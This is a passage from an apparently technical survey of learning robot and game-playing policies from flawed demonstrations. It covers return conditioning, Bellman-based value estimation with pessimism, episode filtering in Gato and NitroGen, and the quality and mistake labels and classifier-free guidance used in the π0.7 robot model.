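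Their replacement uses each game's recordings to calculate, for every possible return, what share of the episodes with that return came from the last 10% of the demonstrator's training, when its play should have been most skilful. Returns with a larger share get more weight. If, during the first 20 steps, the model's predicted returns differ from those in the data, the method also shifts the predictions towards the recorded frequencies. Neither change requires retraining the model.

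Tatematsu and Wachi tested the existing 200-million-parameter model on 39 games, with 50 attempts at each. The average over the middle half of the scores rose from 135% to 173% of human performance. The new weights alone gave 161%, and the adjusted predictions alone gave 137%. Scores improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. In Frostbite, the score dropped from 50% to 19% of human performance, so a target that is common among late recordings is not always the best one. The results come from a single trained model, so they don't show how much the benefit would vary with retraining.

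### Histories unlike the training data

Even with a reasonable target return, a sequence model's small errors can compound, as they do in plain behaviour cloning, until its history is unlike any in the training data.

In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift by training a separate network to predict the next state from the recent history and the chosen action. They averaged its errors over ten steps and set a warning threshold that only 5% of the averages exceeded on recordings held back from training. While Decision Transformer moved through a medium-sized maze, the error rose above the threshold and stayed there for long stretches.

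Their remedy starts with four candidate histories, the model's last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and rejects any whose recent prediction errors exceed the threshold. The model proposes an action from each remaining history, and a value-estimating network picks the best. This requires a retrained model that also predicts the next state and learns partly from the value estimates. The table gives results for the maze, averaged over three training runs with 100 episodes each.

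| Model and history | Score | Steps above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Decision Transformer, 20 steps | 8.7 | 45.2% |
| Retrained model, 20 steps | 56.3 | 30.1% |
| Retrained model, cut to 1 step after a warning | 58.2 | 11.5% |
| Retrained model, history chosen by value alone | 60.1 | 28.7% |
| Retrained model, unreliable histories rejected first | 68.6 | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement came from retraining. Rejecting unreliable histories added 8.5 points over choosing by value alone, and did better than cutting the history short after every warning. In the paper's main results, the full method scores slightly lower, at 66.1. The fall in warnings is weaker evidence, because the method selects histories partly by the same measure.

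Warnings do not always mean the model is failing. On one hopping-robot data set, the original Decision Transformer exceeded the threshold on 25% of steps but still scored 82.7. Gautam and colleagues also compared different histories rather than different targets, so their results do not show whether an unreachable target worsens the drift.

Shorter histories could also have helped by letting the model join parts of different episodes. When its input no longer includes where it started, the model can follow any recording that passes through its current position, as the cleaning robot would need to do at the table. Elastic Decision Transformer, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among the attempts to solve this stitching problem, also varies the length of the history. Gautam and colleagues' maze requires stitching, so some of their gain may come from joining episodes and some from avoiding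 unreliable histories.

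## Learning from flawed data by estimating the value of actions

Return conditioning rates an action by the total reward that happened to follow it, so bad luck or a later mistake counts against a good action. Most offline reinforcement learning methods instead estimate the action's value, the average return it would bring if good decisions followed. An agent can then avoid a mistake that its demonstrators usually make, as long as the data contain a better action often enough.

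### The Bellman update

Suppose a corridor is 100 steps long and has three junctions. Each junction has four doors, of which one leads onward and three lead to dead ends. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the far end. At each junction, the demonstrators choose the correct door 40% of the time and the same wrong door 60% of the time. A clone that samples its actions succeeds 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, and a greedy clone never succeeds.

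Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then making the best choice at every later step. The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, estimates it from recorded steps:

Q(s, a) ← r + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the average reward recorded after the action, P(s′ | s, a) is how often situation s′ came next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learner repeats the update until the estimates settle, then takes the action with the highest estimate in each situation. 1,000 recordings from the corridor would give roughly the following figures.

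| Junction | Recordings that reach it | Right door chosen | Demonstrators' success after the right door | Estimated value of the right door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 400 | 16% | 1 |
| Second | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1 |
| Third | 160 | 64 | 100% | 1 |

At the third junction, the right door always led to the end, so its value is 1, while the wrong door's value is 0. The best choice there is worth 1, so the right door at the second junction is also worth 1, even though the demonstrators who took it went on to choose the wrong door 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, the right door at the first junction is worth 1, and the agent succeeds every time.

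Conditioning on success would work here too, because 64 recordings succeed. With ten junctions, only about one recording in 9,500 would succeed. Suppose we instead collect 100 recordings starting at each of the ten junctions. There is only about a 1% chance that any of them runs from the first junction to the end, but we can expect at least 40 examples of the right door at every junction. The Bellman update passes value back from each junction to the one before, which combines parts of different recordings into a complete route.

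The update also averages over chance outcomes. If the right door jams half the time, its value is half that of the next junction, however many recordings show a demonstrator getting through.

### Why rarely recorded actions look too good

These averages are reliable only if they are based on enough data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the best action always gets a reward of 0.5, and every other action gets 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose 480 of 500 recordings show the best action, and 20 other actions appear once each. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of those 20 got a reward of 1. If so, an agent that picks the action with the highest recorded average will choose a bad one and get 0.25 on average, although 96% of the recordings show the best action.

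Overestimated action values are a bigger problem in longer tasks. The maximum in the Bellman update tends to select overestimates, which the update then passes back to earlier steps. A neural network also estimates the value of actions that nobody recorded, and the data cannot correct the estimates that are too high.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer recordings. For a single choice, Rashidinejad and colleagues pick the action with the highest

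r̂(a) − √(log(2K/δ) / 2n(a))

where r̂(a) is the action's average recorded reward, n(a) is the number of times it was recorded, K is the number of actions and δ is a small allowed chance of error. With δ = 1/500, the penalty in the example is 0.10 for the best action and 2.23 for an action recorded once. The best action scores 0.40 and a lucky rival scores −1.23. A rival would need about 14 recordings, all of them paying 1, to overtake it.

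With no penalty, the agent picks the action with the highest raw average. With a very large one, it picks the most common action, just as a greedy clone does. If the right action makes up more than half of the data, the greedy clone is hard to beat, because its chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially as data accumulates. The guaranteed limit on the pessimistic method's loss shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of recordings. But when the right action is in the minority, the greedy clone can fail completely, while the pessimistic method still works.

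Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when there is only one situation, no single penalty setting gives the best rate in both cases. With two or more situations but still one decision per episode, their pessimistic method comes close to the best possible rate for any mixture of good and bad data.

### What the data must cover

Many earlier guarantees for offline reinforcement learning required the data to cover everything that any policy might do. Pessimism relaxes this, because the agent can avoid whatever the data do not cover. The data need only include the situations and actions of one good policy. Formally, there must be a finite number C such that

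d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

for every situation s and action a. Here d(s, a) is the share of the good policy's steps on which it takes action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the same share in the recordings. If the good policy made all the recordings itself, C is 1.

In the version of the 20-step task that gives a point for every right action, A and B take the right action 40% of the time at the step where they share a mistake. The perfect policy always takes it, so C is 1/0.4 = 2.5. In the pass-or-fail version, the situation also includes whether a slip has already happened. After the last step, 16.3% of recordings have no slips, so C rises to 1/0.163 = 6.1.

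If A and B made their shared mistake every time, no finite C would work for the perfect policy. The pessimistic learner should still come close to the best policy that the data cover, but the data would give it no evidence that the right action is good.

### When value estimates beat cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches on tasks where no episode can earn more than 1 point in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper limits on the loss relative to the best policy are:

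| Method | Limit on the loss |
| --- | --- |
| Cloning | (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N |
| Pessimistic value estimates | √(CSH/N) + CSH/N |

S is the number of possible situations, N is the number of recorded steps and H is the horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The first term for cloning is the performance lost by copying the demonstrators' mistakes. It does not contain N, so more data will not reduce it. Both terms for value estimation shrink as N grows.

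If the demonstrator is perfect and C is 1, there are no mistakes to copy, and the only loss comes from situations missing from the recordings, where neither method has data. Kumar and colleagues prove that in this setting no offline method can improve on cloning's worst-case performance by more than logarithmic factors. C can exceed 1 even with a perfect demonstrator, for instance if the robot later starts from different places.

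Value estimates can also help with nearly perfect demonstrations if few situations are critical, meaning that only a few actions there are good enough. A gripper can approach a cup along many paths but has to close on it precisely. In the corridor, suppose most directions are fine on the 97 open steps and only the three junctions are critical. A clone with a 2% chance of a bad action at every step succeeds 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A learner that uses recorded rewards can quickly work out which directions are good enough on the open steps, so it might err only at the junctions. If its error rate there were also 2%, it would succeed 94% of the time (0.98³). On a narrow ledge where every step is critical, both would succeed 13% of the time.

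The formal proof covers a simplified case in which the recordings include every action in every situation a minimum number of times, which real expert demonstrations rarely do.

### Can noisy data be better than expert data?

Kumar and colleagues also argue that an agent trained by value estimation on noisy recordings can outperform one cloned from the same number of expert recordings. If the expert never makes an error, the recordings don't show what errors lead to. Noisy recordings show which errors are harmless and which end in failure, and value estimation can learn from the failures.

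Their theorem gives only weak support for this. In the setting they highlight, the upper bound on the loss grows with √H for learning from noisy data and with H for cloning expert data, where H is the horizon. But no policy can lose more than 1 point in these tasks, so a bound that grows with √H guarantees nothing when the horizon is long.

The experiments are more convincing. In one set, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. The researchers generated the expert data by running a script and discarding the failed episodes. The noisy data came from a less accurate version of the script, which handled the drawers successfully only about 40–50% of the time. Each data set had 5,000 episodes. The researchers estimated values with conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method.

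| Task | Clone, expert data | Untuned Q-learning, expert data | Tuned Q-learning, expert data | Q-learning, noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object first | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The gain from noisy data is large even compared with tuned Q-learning on expert data, so it does not come only from replacing cloning. The tuning used only the recordings, with no extra trials. Without it, Q-learning was often no better than cloning and sometimes much worse. In a medium-sized maze, untuned Q-learning succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the clone and 55.9% for the tuned version.

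Cloning also did well on several other tasks. On human demonstrations with a simulated hand, the clone opened a door 86.3% of the time and tuned Q-learning 79.1%, while the two were about equal at twirling a pen. In small grid worlds, cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the agent started from the same places, but value-based methods did much better when the starting places differed. In all the larger experiments, the researchers reported the best version of the clone saved during training, which gave cloning an advantage.

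A final comparison tested how far ahead the Bellman update needs to look. A simpler, one-step method estimates how well each action works if the demonstrators make all the later decisions, then improves on their policy once. In the corridor, this would value the right door at the first junction at 16%, which is still better than 0%, so one improvement is enough there. It is not enough if a good first move looks worse than a mediocre one because the demonstrators usually fail to follow it up. On noisy data from seven Atari games, full Q-learning beat the one-step method in five, scoring 158 to 30 on Asterix, but lost in Pong and Q\*bert.

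### Labelling each action as good or bad

Large robot models are awkward to adjust directly towards higher values, partly because many are diffusion or flow models, which cannot easily calculate an action's probability. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used a method closer to return conditioning. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. It receives a label for whether the demonstrated action was better than expected, instead of the return.

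The labels come from a separate value network, which sees the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs 1 point and a failed episode carries a large extra penalty, so the value is minus the number of remaining steps if the episode will succeed, and much lower if it will fail. The advantage of an action is then

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(situation 50 steps later) − V(situation now)

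where V is the predicted value and 50 steps take one second. Suppose the network predicts 600 remaining steps. If it predicts 500 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because the robot has gained 50 steps on what was expected. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 650, the advantage is −100.

An action counts as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The researchers set the threshold so that about 30% of demonstration data counted as good in pretraining, and generally about 40% of the robot's own attempts in later training. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they labelled only about 10% as good. The policy trains on all the data, with "positive" or "negative" as an extra text input, and the user always sets this input to "positive" when running the policy.

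As with return conditioning, an ideal model favours demonstrated actions that get the requested label more often than average in that situation. But the label has three advantages over a whole-episode return:

- **It separates good and bad parts of an episode.** A clumsy grasp can get a negative label in an episode that succeeds, and a neat one can get a positive label in an episode that fails.
- **It averages over later events.** The prediction a second later reflects what usually happens from there, not what happened in that recording. Luck within that second still counts.
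- **It does not ask for a result that is missing from the data.** Every task has some positive labels, although a particular situation may have none.

In the cleaning robot example, the move from door to table has a return of 0, which makes it look useless. A value network that takes only the current position as input would give the door a value of 0 and the table a value of 0.5, because the robot went on from the table to the charger in one of the two recordings. The move to the table gets a positive label because it raises the estimated value.

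Pretraining benefits less from this because the researchers calculated the advantage as the actual return from the rest of the episode minus the predicted value, so it still includes all the later luck. They report that this method worked well with a large and varied data set, and it needed only one prediction per example.

### The training loop and its results

Amin and colleagues first pretrained the value network and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, they trained the policy on demonstrations with every label set to positive, then repeated a cycle:

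1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each episode as a success or failure. An operator may take over to correct a mistake.
2. The value network trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The policy trains on the same data with new labels. Operators' corrections always count as positive.

The value network estimates how well the existing mixture of people and earlier policies would do, rather than the best available policy. One round therefore resembles the one-step method in the Atari comparison, but each round collects new episodes from an improved policy and can improve on it again.

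Compared with the policy trained on demonstrations before it began practising, the final model more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half. Its success rate was about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised hourly output by 50%. On box assembly, output fell after the first round but had doubled after the second.

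These gains come from new data as well as from the labels. The fairest test of the labels is on T-shirts and shorts, where the researchers gave two other methods the same data. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, copies all the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies with much lower output. The paper does not report results for a policy cloned only from the successful attempts, so we can't tell how much a simpler filter would have achieved.

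In another test, the researchers tried to remove the robot's habit of folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no human corrections, but an appendix lists more than 600 correction episodes for the experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own attempts.

### Using values without leaving the data

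A policy that searches for the action with the highest estimated value may choose one whose value is overestimated. *AWLS*, designed for policies cloned from a mix of clean and hesitant behaviour, avoids this by using advantages only to weight demonstrated actions. It keeps a trained robot policy fixed and learns only a small adjustment to the random noise from which the policy generates actions.

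The most favoured action in a training batch gets at most e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of the least favoured. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations of some movement are efficient and 70% are hesitant. If the value network ranks them perfectly and each efficient movement gets 20 times the weight of a hesitant one, efficient movements make up 90% of the weighted data. If the network ranks them wrongly, the policy will favour hesitant movements, but it will still be trained on actions that a demonstrator took.

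Across 12 simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 54.8% to 62.2% with one type of policy and from 58.4% to 65.4% with another. Another method, which adjusts the policy towards high estimated values, reached 60.9% from the same starting policy as the 62.2% result. Scores typically varied by about three points between training runs, so this difference is too small to show that either method is better. The simulated demonstrations came from trained expert programs that usually succeeded, so these results are better evidence about hesitation and inefficiency than about serious mistakes.

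### Learning from a robot's ordinary work

Robots produce recordings of both successes and failures in ordinary use. In *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026) train on these recordings and the original human demonstrations, without corrections or further trials. They point out that offline reinforcement learning has often done worse than imitation on robot data. When the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which of several hundred actions caused a failure, especially if the data cover few alternatives.

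Their value network rates short sequences of actions instead of single actions. It also learns to predict how each sequence will change what the robot sees, which gives it something to learn from at every step. Sequences in the top 40% of estimated values are labelled good, those in the bottom 40% are labelled bad, and the uncertain middle gets no label. All human demonstrations count as good. When the robot acts, the policy proposes several sequences with the good label, and the value network picks the best. The paper reports better results than both imitation and other offline methods, in simulation and on real robots.

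The labels use the value of an action rather than its advantage, so a clumsy movement may get a good label if the robot has already grasped the nut and is likely to succeed. Ren and colleagues found that action values and situation values had a correlation of 0.994 in successful episodes of the square-nut task and 0.955 in failed ones. They take this as a reason to use action values, the simpler measure. But it also suggests that the labels mostly reflect how well the episode was going and give little information about which action to choose. The final ranking avoids this problem because it compares sequences from the same situation.

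### Improving on many tasks at once

Cloning only the successful attempts is simpler than estimating values, and the two can be compared directly when a robot practises. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, did this in simulation, starting from an existing generalist policy that succeeded about 30% of the time at picking up household objects. They trained on up to 144 combinations of objects and rooms, with ten rounds of practice and 20 attempts per task in each round. They compared three methods:

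- **Filtered cloning** trains the policy on its successful attempts.
- **Best-of-32 selection** leaves the policy unchanged, has it propose 32 actions, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.
- **Value-guided training** changes the policy so that it produces actions with higher estimated values.

All three methods raised the robot's success on the tasks it practised. When trained on several tasks at once, best-of-32 selection beat filtered cloning by 15 to 21 percentage points, and value-guided training beat it by 43 to 50. With enough variety in training, the value-based methods also raised success on tasks the robot had not practised, by up to 58 points in new rooms and up to 39 points with new objects. Filtered cloning helped much less on unpractised tasks, and in one test with 64 training tasks it lowered success on new objects by 10.6 points.

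Changing the policy could also make it worse. After practice on 144 tasks, the policy updated by value-guided training picked up unfamiliar wine bottles only 12% of the time, less often than the original policy, while best-of-32 selection succeeded 44% of the time. In a second, more varied set of tasks, none of the methods clearly improved performance on unpractised tasks.

Korniak and colleagues also disagree with Amin and colleagues about how to train the value network. They got their best results by updating each estimate from the next one (the Bellman update) and having the network predict a single number. Amin and colleagues trained theirs on the actual returns of whole episodes and had it predict a range of possible values, which Korniak and colleagues found worked poorly across many tasks. The robots, tasks and training methods all differed, so neither choice is clearly better in general.

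### What can go wrong

Value-based methods need a reward, and a wrong one can do more harm than it would in return conditioning. One example is the robot that can score points by holding a mug in front of the camera. If this trick appears in enough recordings to outweigh any penalty for rare actions, the highest-value policy will use it every time. Even a sensible reward leaves things out. Amin and colleagues' reward favours speed, so if the people marking the episodes overlook a slightly crooked fold, a quick crooked fold will score higher than a slow neat one.

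These methods also need reliable value estimates, and they fail in different ways when the estimates are wrong. A policy that maximises the estimates may choose actions that no demonstrator took. A policy trained on demonstrations weighted or labelled using the estimates usually stays closer to the data, but may learn to prefer the worse demonstrations. Checking the estimates against outcomes in held-back recordings can reveal some errors, but not those for actions missing from the data.

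Some problems require new trials. In the example of the door with two keys, almost every recording succeeds because the demonstrator knows which key fits. A value network without that knowledge will give both keys a value close to 1. After three failed turns, it will still rate another turn highly, because in the recordings persistence nearly always led to success. No demonstrator switched keys, so a pessimistic learner will avoid switching. The agent will open the door only half the time, as the clone did, until it practises and its own failures enter the data.

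## Filtering and quality labels in generalist agents

Estimating the value of actions requires a reward and usually a second network. Developers of large agents have often handled flawed data more simply, by discarding it, training on it without labels, or labelling it so that the model can distinguish good demonstrations from bad.

The original 20-step task, without the shared mistake, allows an exact comparison. Suppose the recordings are unlimited and the model has memory and samples its actions.

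| Treatment of the recordings | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Train on everything, unmarked | 39.5% |
| Keep only A's episodes | 66.8% |
| Label each episode A or B, then ask for A | 66.8% |
| Keep only successful episodes | 100% |
| Label each episode a success or failure, then ask for success | 100% |

Discarding episodes and labelling them lead to the same policy here if both methods sort the episodes in the same way. The sorting criterion matters a great deal, because choosing A's episodes leaves A's slips in the data, whereas choosing successful episodes removes every slip. Labelling may have an advantage with real data sets, which are limited, because a flawed episode may show something useful that no good one does.

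### Gato's rule for discarding episodes

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) chose to discard poor demonstrations. Their agent, Gato, is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Most of the recordings of games and simulated robots came from specialist reinforcement-learning agents. The researchers recorded these agents while they were still learning, so the data included plenty of poor play.

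Gato trained only on episodes whose return was at least 80% of the "expert return" for the task. To find the expert return, the researchers took the specialist's episodes in order, calculated the average return of every run of W consecutive episodes, and kept the highest:

max over j of (Rⱼ + Rⱼ₊₁ + … + Rⱼ₊W₋₁) / W

Here Rⱼ is the return of episode j, and W is a tenth of the episodes or 1,000, whichever is smaller. Suppose a specialist recorded 5,000 episodes and its best 500 consecutive episodes averaged 200 points. Gato would train on every episode that scored 160 or more. Averaging over many episodes prevents one lucky episode from setting the threshold, but a lucky episode from an early, unskilled version of the specialist can still pass. In a pass-or-fail task, the rule keeps only the successes. The rule doesn't work for negative returns, because if the specialist's average is −10, the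 threshold is 80% of that, or −8, which is better than the average.

The survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022) contrasts this use of near-optimal data with the approach of Lee and colleagues, who trained a model on both good and bad play from 41 Atari games and used returns to tell them apart.

Gato's prompts could also act as implicit quality labels. In a quarter of its training sequences, the researchers put part of another episode by the same specialist on the same task before the recording. When they ran Gato, they prompted it with a successful demonstration. They did this mainly to show the model which task to do, but an ideal sequence model would also use the demonstration as evidence of whom to imitate.

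Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores zero. The specialist agents that supplied its Atari data still played Atari better than it did. A separate model trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, compared with 23 for Gato. In the other seven games, that model's demonstrators were also below the human average. This is roughly what we would expect from copying, since filtering raises the average quality of the demonstrations but doesn't add any that are better than the best already in the data.

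In one experiment, Reed and colleagues replaced the filter with return conditioning. They fine-tuned Gato on recordings of a robot stacking blocks and gave it each episode's return instead of removing the failures. With 100 or 1,000 episodes, Gato stacked better than the agent that had made the recordings. With 5,000, its performance fell slightly. They made the change to match an earlier study's methods, so the experiment does not show whether filtering would have done as well.

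### Removing idle time

A rule like Gato's needs a score for every episode, which public recordings rarely have. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used behaviour cloning to train a game-playing agent on internet videos of more than 1,000 games. They looked for videos in which the player had added an on-screen gamepad that lights up when a button is pressed, and trained a network to read the player's actions from it. This gave them 71,000 hours of play by people ranging from beginners to experts.

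A model trained on all of the video predicted "no action" too often, so the researchers kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a joystick at least half the time. This left about 40,000 hours. They describe no filter for skill and tried to include players of all levels. Their rule may sometimes work against skill, since it can remove footage of an expert waiting for an opening while keeping footage of a beginner pressing buttons constantly.

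The gamepad shown in the videos was also masked. Otherwise, the model could have learned to read the player's inputs from it instead of predicting them from the game, much like the driving clone that relied on the brake light instead of the road.

Other flaws stayed in the data. The network labelled the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick positions. Livestream chats covered parts of some screens. Players had also remapped their buttons, so the same press could make a character jump in one video and attack in another. This gives a clone contradictory examples even if both players are excellent.

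The resulting model could complete some tasks in a range of games without any training specific to them. Magne and colleagues tested three tasks per game, with five attempts at each. This is good evidence that a clone can learn something useful from play of very uneven quality without quality labels. They did not compare the model with its demonstrators or with a version trained only on skilled players, so we can't tell how much the weaker play hurt its performance.

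Idle steps can trap a clone. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source vision-language-action model, reports that recorded actions of all zeros, meaning "stay where you are", made the robot freeze. In the earlier example of an operator who pauses before closing the gripper, staying still is by far the most common action at that point. Always taking the most probable action removes rare slips, but here it makes a clone without memory stay still, see the same image again, and stay still forever, so it never closes the gripper.

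The OpenVLA team mostly solved the pausing problem by removing the zero actions from the training data. They also tested RT-2-X, an older model with the same fault, and got it moving by using its second most probable action instead of its most probable one. This repair is crude because it replaces the most probable action even when that action is right. Over 17 tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 70.6% of trials and RT-2-X in 50.6%, counting partial successes as half. The two models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the gap to the pauses.

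Teams sometimes discard data with no obvious flaws. DROID, a large robot data set, made up 10% of OpenVLA's training mixture, but the team dropped it for the last third of training because the model was learning from it too slowly.

### What clean data leave out

*π0* (2024), which describes Physical Intelligence's first generalist robot model, explains the drawback of discarding flawed episodes. Good demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them does not learn how to recover from mistakes, but a model trained only on lower-quality data does not learn to work efficiently and reliably.

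Suppose operators drop a mug in 5% of episodes and pick it up again in 80% of those. A robot that faithfully clones all their episodes succeeds 95% + 5% × 80% = 99% of the time. If we discard every episode with a drop, the robot will probably drop the mug less often, but its own errors will still cause some drops, say in 3% of episodes. Its training data no longer shows anyone picking up a dropped mug, and if it fails whenever it drops one, it succeeds only 97% of the time. Ideally, the robot would drop the mug 3% of the time and recover as often as the operators did, which would give a 99.4% success rate.

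π0 was trained in two stages, first on more than 10,000 hours of varied robot data, then on a smaller, carefully chosen set for each difficult task. This was meant to make the model imitate the good data whenever it could and fall back on recoveries learned in the first stage when something went wrong.

The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0* (2024) says the laundry-folding robot could recover when people interfered with its work, and attributes this to the variety of its training data. It does not compare the robot with one trained only on clean data. π0 also scored higher than OpenVLA on all five tasks in the announcement, but the models differ in design as well as data.

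*π0.5* (2025) describes a stricter second training stage for π0's successor, with robot data limited to successful episodes below a certain length. A length limit removes slow demonstrations, but it probably also removes episodes in which an operator made a mistake and then fixed it, since that takes time. The model would then have to retain most of its recovery behaviour from the first stage.

### Labelling speed, quality and mistakes

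Another option is to keep a failed episode but relabel it with the goal it did achieve. *RoboCat* (2023) did this with a robot agent that receives its task as a picture of the desired result. For failed episodes, training used only "hindsight" goals, which are pictures of what the robot achieved. If the robot was supposed to put a gear on a peg but left it beside the peg, the episode becomes a correct demonstration of putting a gear beside a peg. The model learns from the movement without learning it as a way to do the original task. But a hindsight goal doesn't record whether the movement was quick or clumsy.

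Ai and colleagues added that information in π0.7, the Physical Intelligence model from April 2026 that trained on failures and on recordings of its predecessors. As Ai and colleagues put it in their announcement, the robots' own recordings would ordinarily risk teaching the model lower-quality actions. They therefore added three labels to the text that the model receives with each training example:

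| Label | What it describes | Where it comes from | Setting when the robot runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Whole episode | Number of steps, rounded to the nearest 500 | 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task |
| Quality | Whole episode | Human score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | One segment | Human judgement, yes or no | No |

Most of the robots ran at 50 steps a second, so 500 steps took ten seconds. The text also includes the task and usually the current subtask, such as picking up the peeler. The model can be given a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

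This is return conditioning with three labels in place of the return.

The mistake label can mark a single error that the quality label can miss. If a demonstrator fumbles one grasp in an otherwise excellent episode, every step may get a quality of 5, including the fumble. In the 20-step task, suppose the annotators give all of A's episodes a 5 and all of B's a 3. A model asked for a 5 then succeeds 66.8% of the time, as A does. If the annotators also mark every slip, a model asked for a 5 and no mistakes succeeds every time. Amin and colleagues' labels for π\*0.6 were similarly local, but came from a value network instead of human annotators.

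The speed setting is ambitious but realistic, since about 15% of the episodes were at least that fast. Fewer episodes combine that speed with a quality of 5: only 3%, if a fifth of all episodes have that quality and quality is unrelated to speed. The real share is probably higher, because Ai and colleagues say that faster episodes often have fewer mistakes. Speed would be a risky label by itself, since an episode can also be short because the robot failed early.

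During training, the researchers removed all three labels from 15% of examples and removed each label 5% of the time in the rest. If these omissions were independent, about 73% of examples kept all three labels (0.85 × 0.95³). This teaches the model to work with any combination of labels, including none.

### Strengthening the labels with guidance

Because π0.7 can act with or without labels, a program can compare the two and exaggerate the difference. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, is common in image generation. π0.7 removes noise from its movements in stages, as a diffusion policy does. At each stage, the program makes one prediction with the labels and one without, then uses

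labelled + β × (labelled − unlabelled)

where β sets the strength of the guidance. Ai and colleagues used values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 to improve performance on tasks that need dexterity.

In terms of probabilities, guidance aims for actions in proportion to

π(a | labels) × [π(a | labels) / π(a)]^β

The part in brackets is large for actions that are much more common in recordings labelled as good than in the data as a whole. Suppose operators use a careful grasp 10% of the time and a hasty one 90% of the time, and annotators approve 90% of the careful grasps and 50% of the hasty ones. A model asked for an approved grasp chooses the careful one only 17% of the time, because careful grasps are still rare among the approved ones. With β = 2.2, this rises to about 42%. The figure is approximate because the program applies the guidance to noisy actions at each stage rather than directly to the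 final choice.

Strong guidance can also take the robot outside its data. Suppose the recorded speeds of some movement average 10 centimetres a second, and those in the best episodes average 12. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The guided speeds then have the same spread, but an average of

12 + β × (12 − 10)

This speed is 14.6 at β = 1.3 and 16.4 at β = 2.2, both still fairly common in the best episodes. At β = 10 it is 32, five standard deviations above the average of the best episodes. The guidance raises the speed because good operators move a little faster, but nothing in it limits the increase as β grows. Asking a return-conditioned model for an impossible score can fail in much the same way.

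Ai and colleagues call the values they used moderate and do not report results for stronger ones, so the argument for this risk is based on the mathematics. The right strength presumably varies by task, and finding it would take trial runs.

### Eight models that fold laundry

Ai and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of discarding, ignoring and labelling flawed data. They used human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts, which annotators had rated for speed and fold quality, to make four data sets: the top 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and all of them. They trained two new models on each set, one with labels and one without.

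As the data set grew to include the demonstrations that annotators had rated lowest, the model trained without quality labels could get worse, but the model trained with labels kept improving. So a team that trains without labels may be right to discard its worst data, but a team that uses labels may lose useful data by doing so.

Ai and colleagues show these results only in a plot, with no success rates in the text, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. They apparently trained just one model for each condition. The experiment also covers only one task, and its flaws, slowness and untidy folds, are easy to see in a video, so the results may not carry over to flaws that are harder to rate.

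A second set of tests removed one ingredient at a time from the full model and measured its performance at laundry, espresso making and box building. Removing either the labels or the episodes that earlier robots had recorded during evaluations made it worse on every task. The largest differences were in successes per hour. These results also appear only in plots.

Neither test cleanly isolates one factor. A model without labels cannot use guidance on them, so if the full model used guidance in the first test, that test measured the combined effect of labels and guidance. The second test removed the robots' recordings, including those from the π\*0.6 specialists, which had become very good at these tasks through practice. This took away some of the best demonstrations along with many flawed ones.

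On these tasks, π0.7 roughly matched the success rates of the separate π\*0.6 specialists and completed more boxes and more varied laundry per hour. The paper and announcement give these comparisons as charts. The specialists' recordings also help explain this result. The specialists had already discovered how to do the tasks well, and labels may have let π0.7 pick out their best work.

### When worse-looking demonstrations are more useful

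When we filter demonstrations or label their quality, we assume that we can recognise a good one by looking at it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a method that estimates how each demonstration affects the robot that learns from it.

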